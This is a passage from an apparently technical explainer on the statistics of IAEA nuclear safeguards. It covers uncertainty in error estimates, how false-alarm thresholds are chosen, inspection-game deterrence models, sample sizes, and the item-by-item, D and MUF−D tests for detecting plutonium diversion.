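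*The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty in IAEA safeguards* (Burr, Krieger and colleagues, 2016) examines how many past measurements are enough. It starts with a real case in which inspectors measured four drums of uranium oxide powder at each of three inspections. To separate the operator's error from the inspector's, the usual method first estimates the variance of the drums' true contents from how much the operator's and inspector's results rise and fall together. Four drums were too few for this estimate, which came out negative in two of the three inspections, although a variance cannot be negative.

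They then simulated a store of 200 items. The operator's measurements had a random error of 1% and a systematic error of 0.1%, and the inspector's had 5% and 0.5%. In each of at least 100,000 runs, the program generated a set of past measurements and estimated the errors from them. It then used the estimates to calculate how many items the inspector should remeasure to have a 95% chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg, with a false-alarm probability of 5%. Using the true errors instead of the estimates gave 22 items.

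| Past inspections | Items measured at each | Typical error in the answer (root mean square) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 | 12.9 items |
| 3 | 5 | 8.0 items |
| 5 | 100 | 6.3 items |

With two inspections of two items each, an inspector could easily conclude that ten items were enough, or that 35 were necessary. Burr and colleagues judged this sample too small, and thought that three to five inspections of ten items each would usually be feasible. Even 100 items per inspection, which they called unrealistic, left a typical error of more than a quarter of the right answer. This is probably because 500 pairs from five inspections still contain only five values of the systematic error.

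Bonner and colleagues ran a similar simulation with five inspections of ten items. Estimates of the operator's random error were typically off by between 8% and 37%, depending on the shape of the error distribution. Estimates of the systematic error, which dominates in a large balance, were less accurate, typically off by about 50% whatever the shape.

This matters for the false-alarm probability because the threshold is a multiple of the *estimated* σ_MUF, while the frequency of alarms depends on the *true* one. If the true value is c times the estimate, the real false-alarm probability is

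1 − Φ(z(1−α)/c)

| True σ_MUF ÷ estimated σ_MUF | Stated α of 5% | Stated α of 1% | 3σ limit (stated α of 0.13%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.75 | 1.4% | 0.1% | 0.003% |
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.13% |
| 1.25 | 9.4% | 3.1% | 0.8% |
| 1.5 | 14% | 6.0% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 21% | 12% | 6.7% |

A ratio of 1.5 is quite possible. At the plant with 100 batches, a true systematic error of 0.75% instead of 0.5% would be enough to produce it. The inspector would then get about 14 false alarms in 100 balances instead of the stated five. The false-alarm rate increases by a larger factor when the limit is stricter. If the true σ_MUF is twice the estimate, a 5% test raises about four times as many false alarms as stated, and a 3σ test about 50 times as many. Quoting a false-alarm probability of 0.13% therefore implies knowing the measurement errors far better than these studies suggest is usual.

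An estimate that is too high causes fewer false alarms but more missed losses. If the invented line's true σ_MUF is 2.43 kg but the inspector believes it is 3.24 kg, the chance of detecting a loss of 8 kg falls from 95% to 86%. Bonner and colleagues tested how errors in the estimates affect the detection probability over twelve monthly balances, assuming typical errors of 30% in the random part and 50% in the systematic part. For a test on the running total of MUF, the nominal probability of detecting one particular loss was 50%, but the 95% range ran from 11% to 92%. Some other tests were much less sensitive to these errors.

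### Large plants

Relative errors stay roughly the same as plants get bigger, but a significant quantity of plutonium remains 8 kg. With an uncertainty of 1%, a plant could handle about 243 kg of plutonium a year and still detect the loss of 8 kg with 95% probability at a 5% false-alarm rate. Commercial reprocessing plants handle far more than that.

Rokkasho was designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Miller estimated in 1990 that accountancy there could reliably detect only plutonium losses of 246 kg or more, which implies an annual throughput of about 7,500 kg. One significant quantity is roughly 0.1% of that. To detect it as reliably, the operator would have to reduce the uncertainty in the whole material balance to about 0.03% of throughput, which is the target value for weighing one object on an electronic balance. Even for pure plutonium oxide, the best target value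 for the chemical analysis alone is 0.07%.

Miller's figure depends on the 1% benchmark, which may be too pessimistic for a modern plant. As a rough check, the current target values for the systematic errors of volume, density, sampling and the best routine analysis combine to about 0.3% for dissolved spent fuel in a new plant. If those errors persisted all year and every other measurement were perfect, σ_MUF would be about 23 kg and the detectable loss about 75 kg. That is less than a third of Miller's figure but still more than nine significant quantities.

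Bonner and four colleagues, all but one of the five from the IAEA, acknowledged in 2017 that large plants cannot make σ_MUF small enough to detect one significant quantity with 95% probability at a 5% false-alarm rate. According to Lyman, the agency used to set a looser goal for such plants, based on what their instruments could detect, but apparently dropped it around 1991. Lyman suggests that the agency may have done this to hide how poor the detection capability was.

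Miller had named three developments that could change the situation: smaller measurement errors in the process area, weekly balances and better measurement of waste. Fifteen years later, Lyman found little progress on any of them. Lyman's main evidence on measurement errors was that the IAEA's expected uncertainty for reprocessing was still 1%. *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) repeated this argument, but it is weak. The 1% figure dates from the 1970s and the agency never revised it, so it would have stayed the same even if instruments had improved.

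Lyman's other two points are stronger. A full physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week, so it can't be done weekly, and frequent balances have to rely on estimates of the material still inside the equipment. New neutron counters had made waste measurements more precise, but mainly for pure, well-understood material, and waste is seldom pure or well understood.

The main reply to Miller is that the IAEA does not rely on an annual balance alone. More frequent balances make an abrupt diversion much easier to detect, because less plutonium passes through in each period. At Rokkasho's planned throughput, 1% of a week's plutonium is only about 1.4 kg. A diversion spread over the year is harder to detect.

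The usefulness of seals and cameras does not depend on how accurately anyone can measure plutonium. Some reprocessing plants have seals on tanks of plutonium solution, and cameras that watch the spent fuel pool and the transfer of fuel to the machine that chops it up. A thief who breaks a seal to take 8 kg leaves the same evidence in a large plant as in a small one. Kuperman and colleagues accept that these measures are useful but do not think they can replace better accounting, since a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves and pumps for seals and cameras to cover.

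Inspectors can also stay at a plant continuously to check transfers as they happen, but this is expensive. In 2009 the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group that studies how to control such materials, recommended that monitoring under a proposed treaty use random visits at short notice instead. It expected the resulting increase in measurement uncertainty to be fairly moderate.

These measures make diversion harder than Miller's 246 kg suggests, since that figure describes only what the annual balance can detect. Bonner and colleagues note, however, that the detection probability of improved cameras and remote radiation detectors is "difficult to quantify", so it is unclear how much harder. The agency can calculate the chance that a balance will reveal the loss of 8 kg, which is low, but it has no comparable figure for the cameras and seals meant to compensate for that weakness.

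Lyman considered the safeguards system at Rokkasho state of the art, but found no published claim that it could meet the IAEA's detection goals. The system's designers said their success depended above all on open cooperation from Japan and the operator, which inspectors could not expect from a state diverting plutonium. To save money, the IAEA also shares its on-site laboratory with the operator, which creates opportunities for tampering.

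Rokkasho has never run for a full year at the capacity Miller assumed. In August 2024 its operator, Japan Nuclear Fuel Limited, postponed the plant's completion again, to the fiscal year ending March 2027.

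## How the false-alarm probability is chosen

The 5% false-alarm probability in most of the examples above dates from the 1970s, when an advisory group proposed it to the IAEA. Statisticians can calculate the consequences of choosing 5% or 1%, but the choice depends on how much harm a false alarm does compared with a missed diversion. Specialists have disagreed about that since at least 1981.

### The goals of 1977

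The model safeguards agreement commits the IAEA to the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities, but does not define these terms. The agency asked its Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation (SAGSI), a panel of technical experts, to quantify them. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) reports that SAGSI worked on the problem for several years and decided to quantify four things: the significant quantity, the time within which inspectors should detect its loss, the probability of detecting the loss, and the probability of a false alarm.

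SAGSI sent its proposals to the agency's Director of Safeguards in 1977. According to Lyman, they included a detection probability of 90 to 95% and a false-alarm probability of 5%. SAGSI described its numbers as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and the agency accepted them on that basis.

The amount and the two probabilities depend on one another. Rearranging the detection formula gives

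amount to be detected ÷ σ_MUF = z(1−α) + z(1−β)

where z(1−β) is the standard normal value for the desired detection probability. With 5% false alarms and 90% detection, the right-hand side is 2.93, so a plant can meet the goals for 8 kg of plutonium if its σ_MUF is no more than 2.73 kg. With 95% detection the limit is the familiar 2.43 kg. Once a plant's σ_MUF is known, fixing any two of the three goals settles the third.

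Some of SAGSI's other numbers are as open to dispute as the 5%. Cochran argues that the significant quantities of plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times smaller. If the goal were 1 kg instead of 8 kg, the 5% test on the invented process line would have an 11% chance of detecting the loss instead of 95%, and no plausible change in α would make up for that. Cochran also found it puzzling that the IAEA gives itself a month to detect the loss of fresh plutonium when it estimates that plutonium metal could be made into bomb components in seven to ten days.

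### Fitting the goal to the plant

A large reprocessing plant cannot meet all these goals at once. The looser goal that the IAEA once set for such plants, the "accountancy verification goal", kept the two probabilities and let the amount grow. According to Lyman, the agency derived it from the expected accountancy capability, which is the formula behind Miller's 246 kg for Rokkasho. For a plant of that size, with a σ_MUF of about 75 kg, the agency had three options:

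| What the agency keeps | What has to change |
| --- | --- |
| 5% false alarms and 95% detection | The goal rises from 8 kg to 246 kg |
| A goal of 8 kg and 5% false alarms | Detection falls from 95% to 6% |
| A goal of 8 kg and 95% detection | False alarms rise from 5% to 94% |

The accountancy verification goal was the first option. It gave outsiders a realistic figure for what a balance could detect, but it was a poor target because it grew with the measurement error. An operator with twice the measurement error would have had a goal twice as large, and would have met it just as easily.

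Lyman notes that the term is missing from the IAEA's 2001 glossary and from its revised Safeguards Criteria of 1991, which list the verification activities for each type of facility. Some people described the removal as a tightening of standards, since the goal was again one significant quantity everywhere, but Lyman suspected the motive was concealment. The removal did not make any material balance more sensitive.

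The IAEA's 2001 glossary defines success mainly by the work inspectors do. They fully attain the goal for a facility when they have satisfied all the relevant Safeguards Criteria and promptly resolved every anomaly involving one significant quantity or more. By this definition, they could apparently attain the goal at a plant whose annual balance had a 6% chance of revealing a loss of 8 kg.

### From one glossary to the next

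In the 2001 edition of its Safeguards Glossary, the IAEA stated that the false-alarm probability is "usually set at 0.05 or less". In a separate entry on statistical errors, it called the chosen value very small and gave 0.01 as an example. The 2022 edition keeps the entry on statistical errors, with the same example, but drops the safeguards-concepts entry on false-alarm probability, which had given the 0.05 limit.

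The 1% figure was already in the 2001 edition, and neither edition makes it a rule, so the two editions don't show that the agency tightened its standard from 5% to 1%. An evaluator who uses the 2σ limits that the 2022 edition also mentions would have a false-alarm probability of 2.3% for apparent losses.

The treatment of the detection probability changed more. In 2001 the agency used two standard levels, 90% ("high") and 20% ("low"), to decide how many items inspectors should check. The 2022 edition instead describes the State-level concept, under which the agency considers a country's nuclear activities and capabilities as a whole. Previously it applied much the same checks to every facility of a given type, whatever the country.

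Under the new system, analysts work out the technically plausible paths by which a country could acquire material for a weapon. They set objectives for detecting steps along each path and give each objective a performance target, such as a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a certain period. They then choose how often and how thoroughly to inspect, considering, among other things, the quality of the country's own accounting system and the IAEA's past experience there. The IAEA has drawn up all its State-level approaches this way since 2014.

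As a result, two identical plants in different countries may now have different detection targets. Outsiders cannot easily compare these targets, because the agency keeps each country's approach in an internal document. The IAEA does not mention the false-alarm probability, α, in its entries on performance targets, so the new system apparently changed how the agency chooses β but not how it chooses α.

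### Fewer false alarms or more detection

The IAEA's stated reason in 2001 for keeping α small was to limit the number of discrepancies and false anomalies that inspectors must investigate. A MUF that fails the statistical test counts as a possible anomaly, which inspectors cannot ignore. Each false alarm therefore takes time that they could spend elsewhere.

Mullen and Reardon (1981), in *Analysis of the Impact of Safeguards Criteria*, tried to measure the effect of changing α. They varied seven inputs to a computer model of inspections at plants that make low-enriched uranium fuel, and ran 62 combinations. They used values of α from 1% to 10%, in line with the recommendations of various working groups.

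Mullen and Reardon concluded that α had only a minor effect on detection, but it is minor only compared with the effect of the inspectors' measurement quality. Their regression implies that raising α from 1% to 10% cut the probability of missing a diversion by about 21 percentage points on average, while going from the worst measurement quality to the best cut it by about 66 points. They also found that α hardly affected the cost of inspections, but their cost figure covered routine inspections. They did not work out what an investigation after an alarm would involve, so they left out the cost that the IAEA gives as its reason for keeping α small.

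Lyman argues for accepting more false alarms. Four years after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Lyman considered the goals of the 1970s too lax for a world in which terrorists might obtain plutonium. People had come to tolerate much more sensitive airport screening because they thought preventing another attack was worth an occasional false alarm. Lyman thought safeguards on civilian plutonium should become stricter in the same way.

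The airport comparison is only partly convincing. A screener can usually settle a false alarm in minutes by opening a bag, whereas a plant operator may have to stop production and clean out the equipment. Also, as Lyman acknowledges, the IAEA has no formal authority to deal with theft by terrorists, which is the responsibility of each country. The benefit of a looser threshold also varies greatly between plants, as the probabilities of detecting an 8 kg loss show:

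| σ_MUF | α = 5% | α = 10% | α = 20% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.43 kg | 95% | 98% | 99% |
| 4 kg | 64% | 76% | 88% |
| 8 kg | 26% | 39% | 56% |
| 75 kg | 6% | 12% | 23% |

The most precise plant has little detection left to gain from a higher α. At the two plants in the middle, doubling α from 5% to 10% adds 12 or 13 percentage points to the detection probability and 5 to the false-alarm probability, which might well be worthwhile. At the largest plant, each extra point of detection brings almost a full point of false alarms. Lyman worries most about large plants, where a looser threshold would do very little to improve detection.

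The two sides may also be arguing about different alarms. Mullen and Reardon point out that α has a separate role at each level of decision. At the lowest level, an inspector who finds that some measurements disagree with the operator's does a little more evaluation. At the highest level, the IAEA's Board of Governors reports a country to the UN Security Council. An α that is right for the inspector's decision may be far too high for the board's.

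Suppose that on the invented line an alarm at an α of 10% leads only to a check of the records and a fresh set of measurements. Suppose also that this second stage clears nine in ten of the honest operators who set off the alarm, but wrongly clears one in 20 of the diverters who do. An honest operator then has a 1% chance of failing both stages, and an operator who took 8 kg has a 93% chance. A single test with an α of 1% would catch that diverter only 83% of the time. The second stage has to add new information, because measuring everything again with the same miscalibrated instrument would mostly repeat the original error.

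Whatever figure the agency chooses, it also has to decide what the figure covers. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic (1975), in *Material Accountability and Its Verification*, assume an agreed false-alarm probability for the whole evaluation of a balance. Inspectors then divide it between a test on MUF and a test on the differences between the operator's measurements and their own. If the tests are independent,

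1 − α = (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)

Two tests with a 5% false-alarm probability each would have a total false-alarm probability of 9.75%. To keep the total at 5% with an equal split, each test's probability has to be about 2.5%, which lowers the MUF test's chance of detecting 8 kg on the invented line from 95% to 91%. Avenhaus and Nakicenovic choose the split that gives the highest detection probability against the diverter's best strategy. They say only that inspectors cannot, "for obvious reasons", use values for the total that are too high.

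### How often an alarm would be right

After an alarm, people naturally want to know how likely it is that material is really missing. That depends on how common diversion is. Suppose that one balance in 1,000 hides a diversion of 8 kg and that every plant measures as well as the invented line. Out of 100,000 balances, 100 hide a diversion and 99,900 do not:

| Test | Diversions detected | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
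| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α = 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 2% |
| α = 1% | 83 | 999 | 8% |
| 3σ limit (α = 0.13%) | 61 | 135 | 31% |

If one material balance in 1,000 conceals a diversion, then with a 95% detection probability and a 5% false-alarm probability, 98% of alarms would be false, because honest balances are so much more common. Over 100,000 balances, lowering the false-alarm probability to 1% would avoid about 4,000 false alarms but miss another 12 diversions, or roughly one for every 300 false alarms avoided. Somebody who thinks that missing a bomb's worth of plutonium is worse than 300 needless investigations should therefore prefer 5%, provided the one-in-1,000 assumption is roughly right.

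Nobody knows how often a material balance hides a diversion, so the rates used here are only illustrations. If one balance in 100 hid a diversion, 16% of alarms would be correct at a false-alarm probability (α) of 5%, and 46% at 1%. If one in 10,000 did, the shares would be 0.2% and 0.8%. Whatever the rate, an alarm multiplies the odds of diversion by the detection probability divided by the false-alarm probability, which is 19 for the 5% test and 83 for the 1% test.

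The IAEA does not offer its own starting probability of diversion. It states that its analysis of the paths to a weapon "does not involve judgements about a State's intention" to follow one. This is understandable because its members include the countries it inspects, but without a starting probability the agency can't officially calculate how probable diversion is after an alarm.

Most balances pass, and a pass lowers the probability of a hidden diversion. In the same illustration, passing the 5% test lowers it from one in 1,000 to about one in 19,000, while passing the 1% test lowers it only to about one in 5,800. A stricter threshold therefore makes alarms more believable but passes slightly less reassuring.

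Governments may consider how likely they are to be caught when they decide whether to divert material. The reasoning above instead assumes that diversion occurs at a fixed share of plants.

### Choosing α to deter diversion

Game theory deals with decisions of this kind. It has been applied to arms-control inspections since the early 1960s, when the US government's arms control agency commissioned studies on the subject. In *Applications of Inspection Games*, Avenhaus (2004) introduces the idea with ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport. A passenger who cares only about money compares the fare with the fine multiplied by the chance of an inspection. If the fine is 20 times the fare, dodging costs more on average than buying a ticket once inspectors check more than one passenger in 20.

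In the nuclear version, the players are the inspected state and the inspecting agency. Each outcome has a value for both:

| Outcome | Value to the state | Value to the agency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No diversion, no alarm | 0 | 0 |
| No diversion, false alarm | −f | −e |
| Diversion, detected | −b | −a |
| Diversion, undetected | +d | −c |

All the letters stand for positive numbers. Avenhaus assumes that a false alarm harms the state less than being caught does (f is less than b). For the agency, a false alarm is bad, a detected diversion is worse, and an undetected diversion is worst.

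If the agency inspects, a state that behaves legally gets −f with probability α and otherwise nothing, so its expected payoff is −fα. A state that diverts gets −b with probability 1 − β and d with probability β. Legal behaviour is the state's best reply when

−fα > −b(1 − β) + dβ

which rearranges to

1 − β > (d + fα) / (b + d)

If false alarms do negligible harm, deterring diversion requires a detection probability above d/(b + d), where d is the state's gain from successful diversion and b is its loss from being caught. With 95% detection, diversion is worthwhile only for a state whose gain would be more than 19 times its loss. With 90% detection, the gain would have to be more than nine times the loss. The IAEA's "low" level of 20% deters a state only if its loss would be more than four times its gain.

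The term fα appears because false alarms hurt states that obey the rules, which makes obeying less attractive. The effect is usually small. If b and d are both 10 and f is 1, an α of 5% raises the required detection probability only from 50% to 50.25%. The effect is larger if false alarms are common and the agency treats a falsely accused operator almost as harshly as a proven diverter. With an α of 20%, an f of 8 and the same b and d, the required probability rises to 58%.

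Avenhaus next lets the agency choose α and announce it credibly in advance. Raising α lowers β, and at some value, α₀, the state becomes indifferent between diverting and obeying. Below α₀ the state diverts. Above it the agency only adds false alarms, so its best choice is α₀ itself, at which the state obeys. With b and d at 10, f at 1 and a diversion of 8 kg, the detection formula gives these values:

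| σ_MUF | α₀ |
| --- | --- |
| 2.43 kg | 0.05% |
| 4 kg | 2.3% |
| 8 kg | 16% |
| 75 kg | 48% |

These figures don't support using the same α at every plant. With these payoffs, a 5% test causes about 100 times as many false alarms as deterrence requires at the most precise plant, but fails to deter diversion at the plant with a σ_MUF of 8 kg. To deter diversion at the largest plant, inspectors would have to investigate almost half of an honest operator's balances, which hardly anyone would accept.

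When the agency chooses α₀, nobody diverts plutonium, so every alarm is false. This matters when interpreting the 2% in the earlier illustration, because a test whose alarms are always false may still be useful if it deters everyone from taking plutonium.

This result depends on the agency's commitment to inspect. If it could decide each time whether to bother, it would have no reason to inspect a state that was certain to obey, since it could only produce false alarms. But without inspections, the state would have every reason to divert. Avenhaus shows that, provided inspection would make obeying the better choice, both sides then act unpredictably. The state diverts with probability

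1 / [1 + ((c − a)/e) × ((1 − β)/α)]

The ratio (1 − β)/α is also the factor by which an alarm raises the odds of diversion. A test with a higher ratio makes each alarm stronger evidence of diversion, but it also makes the state divert less often, and the two effects cancel exactly. In this version of the game, the odds that an alarm is right are e/(c − a) whatever the threshold, so the agency can't make its alarms more believable by lowering α.

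The IAEA's agreements commit it to inspect. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) argues that leadership, in which the inspector announces a strategy and sticks to it, applies naturally where the inspector is committed in this way. But the agency's public statements about α are vague, and it now keeps its detection targets internal. A state can only respond to a risk it knows about. However, a diverter who doesn't know the threshold can't plan to stay just below it, so secrecy may also deter some diversions.

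Avenhaus reports that officials often object that these models assume a state might break a treaty it has ratified. The reply is that showing that obeying is a state's best choice requires working out what it would gain by cheating. This seems right, and making the calculation is not an accusation against any state. A more serious problem is finding the numbers the calculation needs.

### The payoffs nobody can measure

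In Munich the fare and the fine are public, and Avenhaus found that the frequency of ticket checks roughly matched the model. The model also predicted that the fines would cover the cost of the inspectors, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they brought in only about half of it. Avenhaus suggests, among other reasons, that regular fare-dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors.

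The values are much harder to find for a nuclear programme. Nobody can measure d, the value to a government of a bomb's worth of plutonium that no one else knows about. The diverting government's loss if it is caught, b, depends on whether it expects other governments to respond with sanctions, an attack or nothing. For the agency, a and c include the harm that a diversion would do to everyone else. The losses from a false alarm, e and f, can be partly measured by counting inspectors' working days and lost production, but they also include damage to the reputations of the agency and the accused country.

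The economist Akira Okada makes the same distinction in the foreword to *Inspection Games over Time* by Avenhaus and Krieger (2020). If the operator is presumed to cheat and the only aim is to detect it as soon as possible, the best inspection strategy depends on technical quantities such as detection probabilities. The model must also include "political parameters" when the aim is deterrence. Fixing α by agreement and then maximising detection, as Avenhaus and Nakicenovic did, removes the need for payoffs that cannot be measured, but it cannot show that the agreed α was a good choice.

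An agency can, however, report how large the ratio d/b would have to be before its test stopped deterring an 8 kg diversion, rather than guess d and b. Ignoring the cost of false alarms, a 5% test on the invented line deters any state that values success at less than 19 times the cost of being caught. With a σ_MUF of 4 kg the limit is about 1.8 times, and with 8 kg it is 0.35 times. At a plant the size of Miller's Rokkasho it is 0.07 times, so the annual balance by itself would deter only a state for which the cost of being caught is at least about 15 times the value of success.

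## How inspectors check the operator's figures

Every number in the invented process line's balance came from the operator. Suppose the operator had removed 8 kg of plutonium shortly before the inventory. An honest measurement would have found 57.9 kg instead of 65.9 kg, and MUF would have been 9.2 kg, above the 5% threshold of 4.0 kg. If the operator falsely records 65.9 kg, MUF stays at 1.2 kg and there is no alarm. The MUF test only checks whether the operator's figures agree with one another, so better instruments would not expose the false entry.

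In what specialists call diversion into D, the diverter takes material and leaves the records unchanged, so some containers hold less than recorded. According to the IAEA, the only way to detect this is to measure those containers and compare the results with the operator's figures. An operator can also falsify the records of what leaves the plant. If the line's operator had declared 11.2 kg of plutonium in waste instead of 3.2 kg, the missing 8 kg would have disappeared from the book inventory. The IAEA calls such entries "MUF tuners" when they are unverified, because an operator can use them to set MUF to any value.

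### Which items to remeasure

Inspectors rarely have time to remeasure everything, so they take samples. They group similar items into strata, such as all the cans of plutonium oxide in one store, so that the same measurement methods suit the whole group. They then pick items at random from each stratum, so that the operator cannot predict which ones they will check and falsify only the others.

An item that contains less than its record states has a defect. Geist (2017), in *IAEA Sampling Plan*, a training guide from Los Alamos, matches three sizes of defect with the measurements that find them:

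| Defect | What is missing | Measurement that finds it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gross | All or most of the material | A radiation check for whether nuclear material is present |
| Partial | A fraction of the material | A radiation measurement of the amount, good to about 10% |
| Bias | A small fraction | Laboratory analysis of a sample, good to better than 1% |

Suppose a store holds 200 cans, each with 2 kg of plutonium. To get 8 kg, a diverter has to empty at least four of them. If inspectors check n of the N cans, each emptied can escapes with probability 1 − n/N, and all r emptied cans escape with a probability of about (1 − n/N)^r. Setting this equal to β, the acceptable probability of a miss, and solving for n gives the IAEA's formula:

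n = N(1 − β^(1/r))

Here r is the goal quantity divided by the average content of an item, rounded up. For a 90% chance of detection, β is 0.1, and 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)) is 87.5, so inspectors check 88 cans. They need to check 32 cans for a 50% chance and 11 for a 20% chance. Geist gives 90% as the usual requirement for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, 50% for low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium, and 20% for checking seals on those less sensitive kinds.

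The formula is an approximation that tends to give a larger sample than needed. The exact detection probability with 88 cans is 90.4%. The approximation is less accurate in very small strata. In an example from *Verification of Nuclear Material Balances* (Avenhaus, Beedgen and Neu, 1980), the operator falsifies three of five items and the inspector checks two. The approximation gives a 22% chance of missing the falsification, but the exact chance is 10%.

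The sample size depends heavily on how much each item contains and how many items there are. If the 200 cans held only 200 g each, a diverter would have to empty 40 of them, and inspectors would need only 12 checks for a 90% chance of detection. If there were 2,000 cans of 2 kg each, the diverter would still have to empty only four, and inspectors would need 876 checks for the same chance of detection.

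All this applies to an inventory, which stays in place while inspectors choose a sample. Material that flows through a plant is harder to sample because, as Avenhaus and colleagues point out, early batches may have left before later ones exist. In one solution, which the IAEA developed for fuel plants, the operator declares operating data almost as they arise, and inspectors visit at random and at short notice. The operator must therefore commit to a figure before knowing whether anyone will check it.

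### When a measurement misses the defect

The sample-size formula assumes that measurement error is negligible, so an inspector will always recognise a falsified can if it is in the sample. That is reasonable if the can is empty. But a diverter could take 40 g from each of the 200 cans. Every can in the sample would then be defective, but missing only 2% of its plutonium, and an inspector using an instrument with a 5% error would seldom detect the loss.

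The detection probability therefore depends on two things: the chance of selecting falsified items and the chance of identifying them. Under the IAEA's procedure, an inspector identifies a defect when the measured value is more than three standard deviations below the declared one. If the relative standard deviation of the measurement is δ and a fraction f of the material is missing, Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, give the probability of identification as

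Φ((f − 3δ) / ((1 − f)δ))

Suppose inspectors measure 88 of the 200 cans with a radiation counter that has a 5% error, and send samples from two other cans to a laboratory with a 0.5% error. If all the errors are random, their chances of detecting the loss of 8 kg are roughly:

| Cans falsified | Taken from each | Chance that the counter flags a falsified can | 88 counter measurements | 2 laboratory analyses | Both together |
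| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 2 kg | 100% | 90% | 4% | 91% |
| 20 | 400 g | 89% | over 99% | 19% | over 99% |
| 40 | 200 g | 13% | 91% | 36% | 94% |
| 70 | 114 g | 2.4% | 53% | 58% | 80% |
| 200 | 40 g | 0.4% | 30% | 98% | 98% |

A diverter who knew this plan would take about 114 g from each of 70 cans. The counter would miss most of these shortages, and the laboratory would have a good chance of receiving only untouched cans. The plan was meant to give a 90% chance of detection but gives only 80% against this strategy. A third laboratory analysis would be worthwhile because it would raise the worst-case detection probability to about 87%.

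Because the diverter chooses how many items to falsify, the IAEA calculates the detection probability for many values of r and reports the lowest. Its software divides the sample among the three kinds of measurement. In Geist's example, a fuel plant has 200 items, each with 5 kg of uranium-235, and the goal is a 50% chance of detecting the loss of 75 kg. The formula gives a sample of ten items, and the software assigns six to checks for gross defects, three to checks for partial defects and one to laboratory analysis. The IAEA warns in its glossary that the detection probability achieved may be lower than the one chosen for the formula, because it also depends on how well the measurement methods identify defects.

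### Testing one item at a time

In the item-by-item test, the inspector subtracts the measured value from the operator's value and divides by the operator's value. Burr and colleagues give the usual rule, which is to raise an alarm if the result exceeds 3δ, where δ now combines the errors of both parties:

δ² = δ_operator² + δ_inspector²

If the operator declares 2.00 kg, the inspector measures 1.80 kg and δ is 5%, the difference is 10%, which is below the 15% limit and raises no alarm. A measurement of 1.65 kg would raise an alarm. The IAEA has historically accepted a sample only if it contains no apparent defects, so a single alarm requires an investigation.

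This makes false alarms more common than the 3σ limit suggests. A single honest can has only a 0.135% chance of exceeding the limit on the loss side. But the inspector runs 88 such tests, and if they are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.00135)^88 = 11%

With a 2σ limit it would be 87%, and inspectors would find an apparent defect in nearly every honest store. To bring the total down to 5%, they would have to raise the limit from 3 to about 3.25 standard deviations. The 88 counter measurements would then detect the removal of 200 g from each of 40 cans about 78% of the time instead of 91%. (Tests repeated over time add up in the same way.)

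The tests are rarely fully independent, because one calibration error can affect every measurement in an inspection. If all the error were shared, the chance of any false alarm would be only 0.135%, but a false alarm would flag all 88 cans at once. Burr and colleagues write that, until their 2016 study, calculations for the item-by-item test treated all errors as random. They derived a version that includes both random and shared errors.

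### Adding up the differences

A diverter who takes 40 g from every can leaves no single suspicious result, but does leave a pattern, since the operator's figures are slightly higher than the inspector's nearly everywhere. The D statistic is designed to pick this up. It takes the average difference between the operator's values (O) and the inspector's (I) in the sample, and scales it up to the whole stratum:

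D = N × (sum of O − I over the sample) / n

If the errors do not depend on the size of the item, the variance of D in an honest stratum is

σ_D² = N²(σ_R²/n + σ_S²)

where σ_R and σ_S are the random and systematic errors of one difference, with the operator's and inspector's errors combined. For the 200 cans, let σ_R be 0.1 kg (5%) and σ_S 0.01 kg (0.5%). With 88 cans in the sample, σ_D is 2.9 kg. Measuring all 200 would reduce it only to 2.4 kg, because the systematic part stays at 2 kg.

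When larger items have larger errors, as they often do in practice, the formula has to allow for differences in item size. In one example from Burr and colleagues, where the true contents varied by 50%, this adjustment raised σ_D by 15%. An inspector who used the simpler formula in that case would set the threshold too low and get more false alarms than intended.

To compare the two tests fairly, they need the same overall false-alarm probability. Setting it at 11% for both, and using only the 88 counter measurements, gives these chances of detecting the loss of 8 kg:

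| How the diverter takes 8 kg | Item-by-item test | D test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 kg from each of 4 cans | 90% | 79% |
| 200 g from each of 40 cans | 91% | 92% |
| 40 g from each of 200 cans | 30% | 94% |

The item-by-item test is better at finding a few empty cans, while the D test is far better at finding a small shortage in all of them. According to *The effectiveness of sampling plans*, the IAEA's sampling plans assume only item-by-item tests. The paper examines whether inspectors could measure fewer items if they also ran a D test on each stratum. The D test uses measurements the inspector already has, but as an additional test it raises the total false-alarm probability unless the inspector tightens the limits.

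In the first row of the table, the diverter empties four cans, and D depends on how many of them happen to be in the sample. Each one sampled adds about 4.5 kg to D, and the variation in their number raises D's standard deviation, σ_D, from 2.9 to 5.3 kg. A planner who used the σ_D for an honest operator (2.9 kg) and assumed a normal distribution would predict 94% detection instead of 79%. *Notes on the MUF-D statistic*, a Los Alamos conference paper, warns that detection probabilities calculated this way "can be far too optimistic".

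### Combining MUF and D

Inspectors have a test for each way of hiding a loss, but a diverter can use both ways at once. A diverter who wants 8 kg could leave 4 kg to pass as measurement error and hide the other 4 kg behind false records. The MUF test and the D test would then each have only 4 kg to detect.

Subtracting D from MUF puts the two halves back together. To calculate D for a whole balance, inspectors add up the strata with the signs they have in the balance equation, so the ending inventory counts as negative. On the invented line, suppose the operator falsely declared an ending inventory of 65.9 kg and the inspectors' sample implied 58.6 kg. The difference of 7.3 kg enters with a minus sign, so D is −7.3 kg:

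MUF − D = 1.2 + 7.3 = 8.5 kg

This is the MUF that the inspectors would have calculated themselves, since 67.1 − 58.6 is also 8.5. The IAEA therefore calls it the inspector's estimate of MUF. It is most useful when inspectors have measured most of the major strata, because they have to accept the operator's figures for any they haven't measured.

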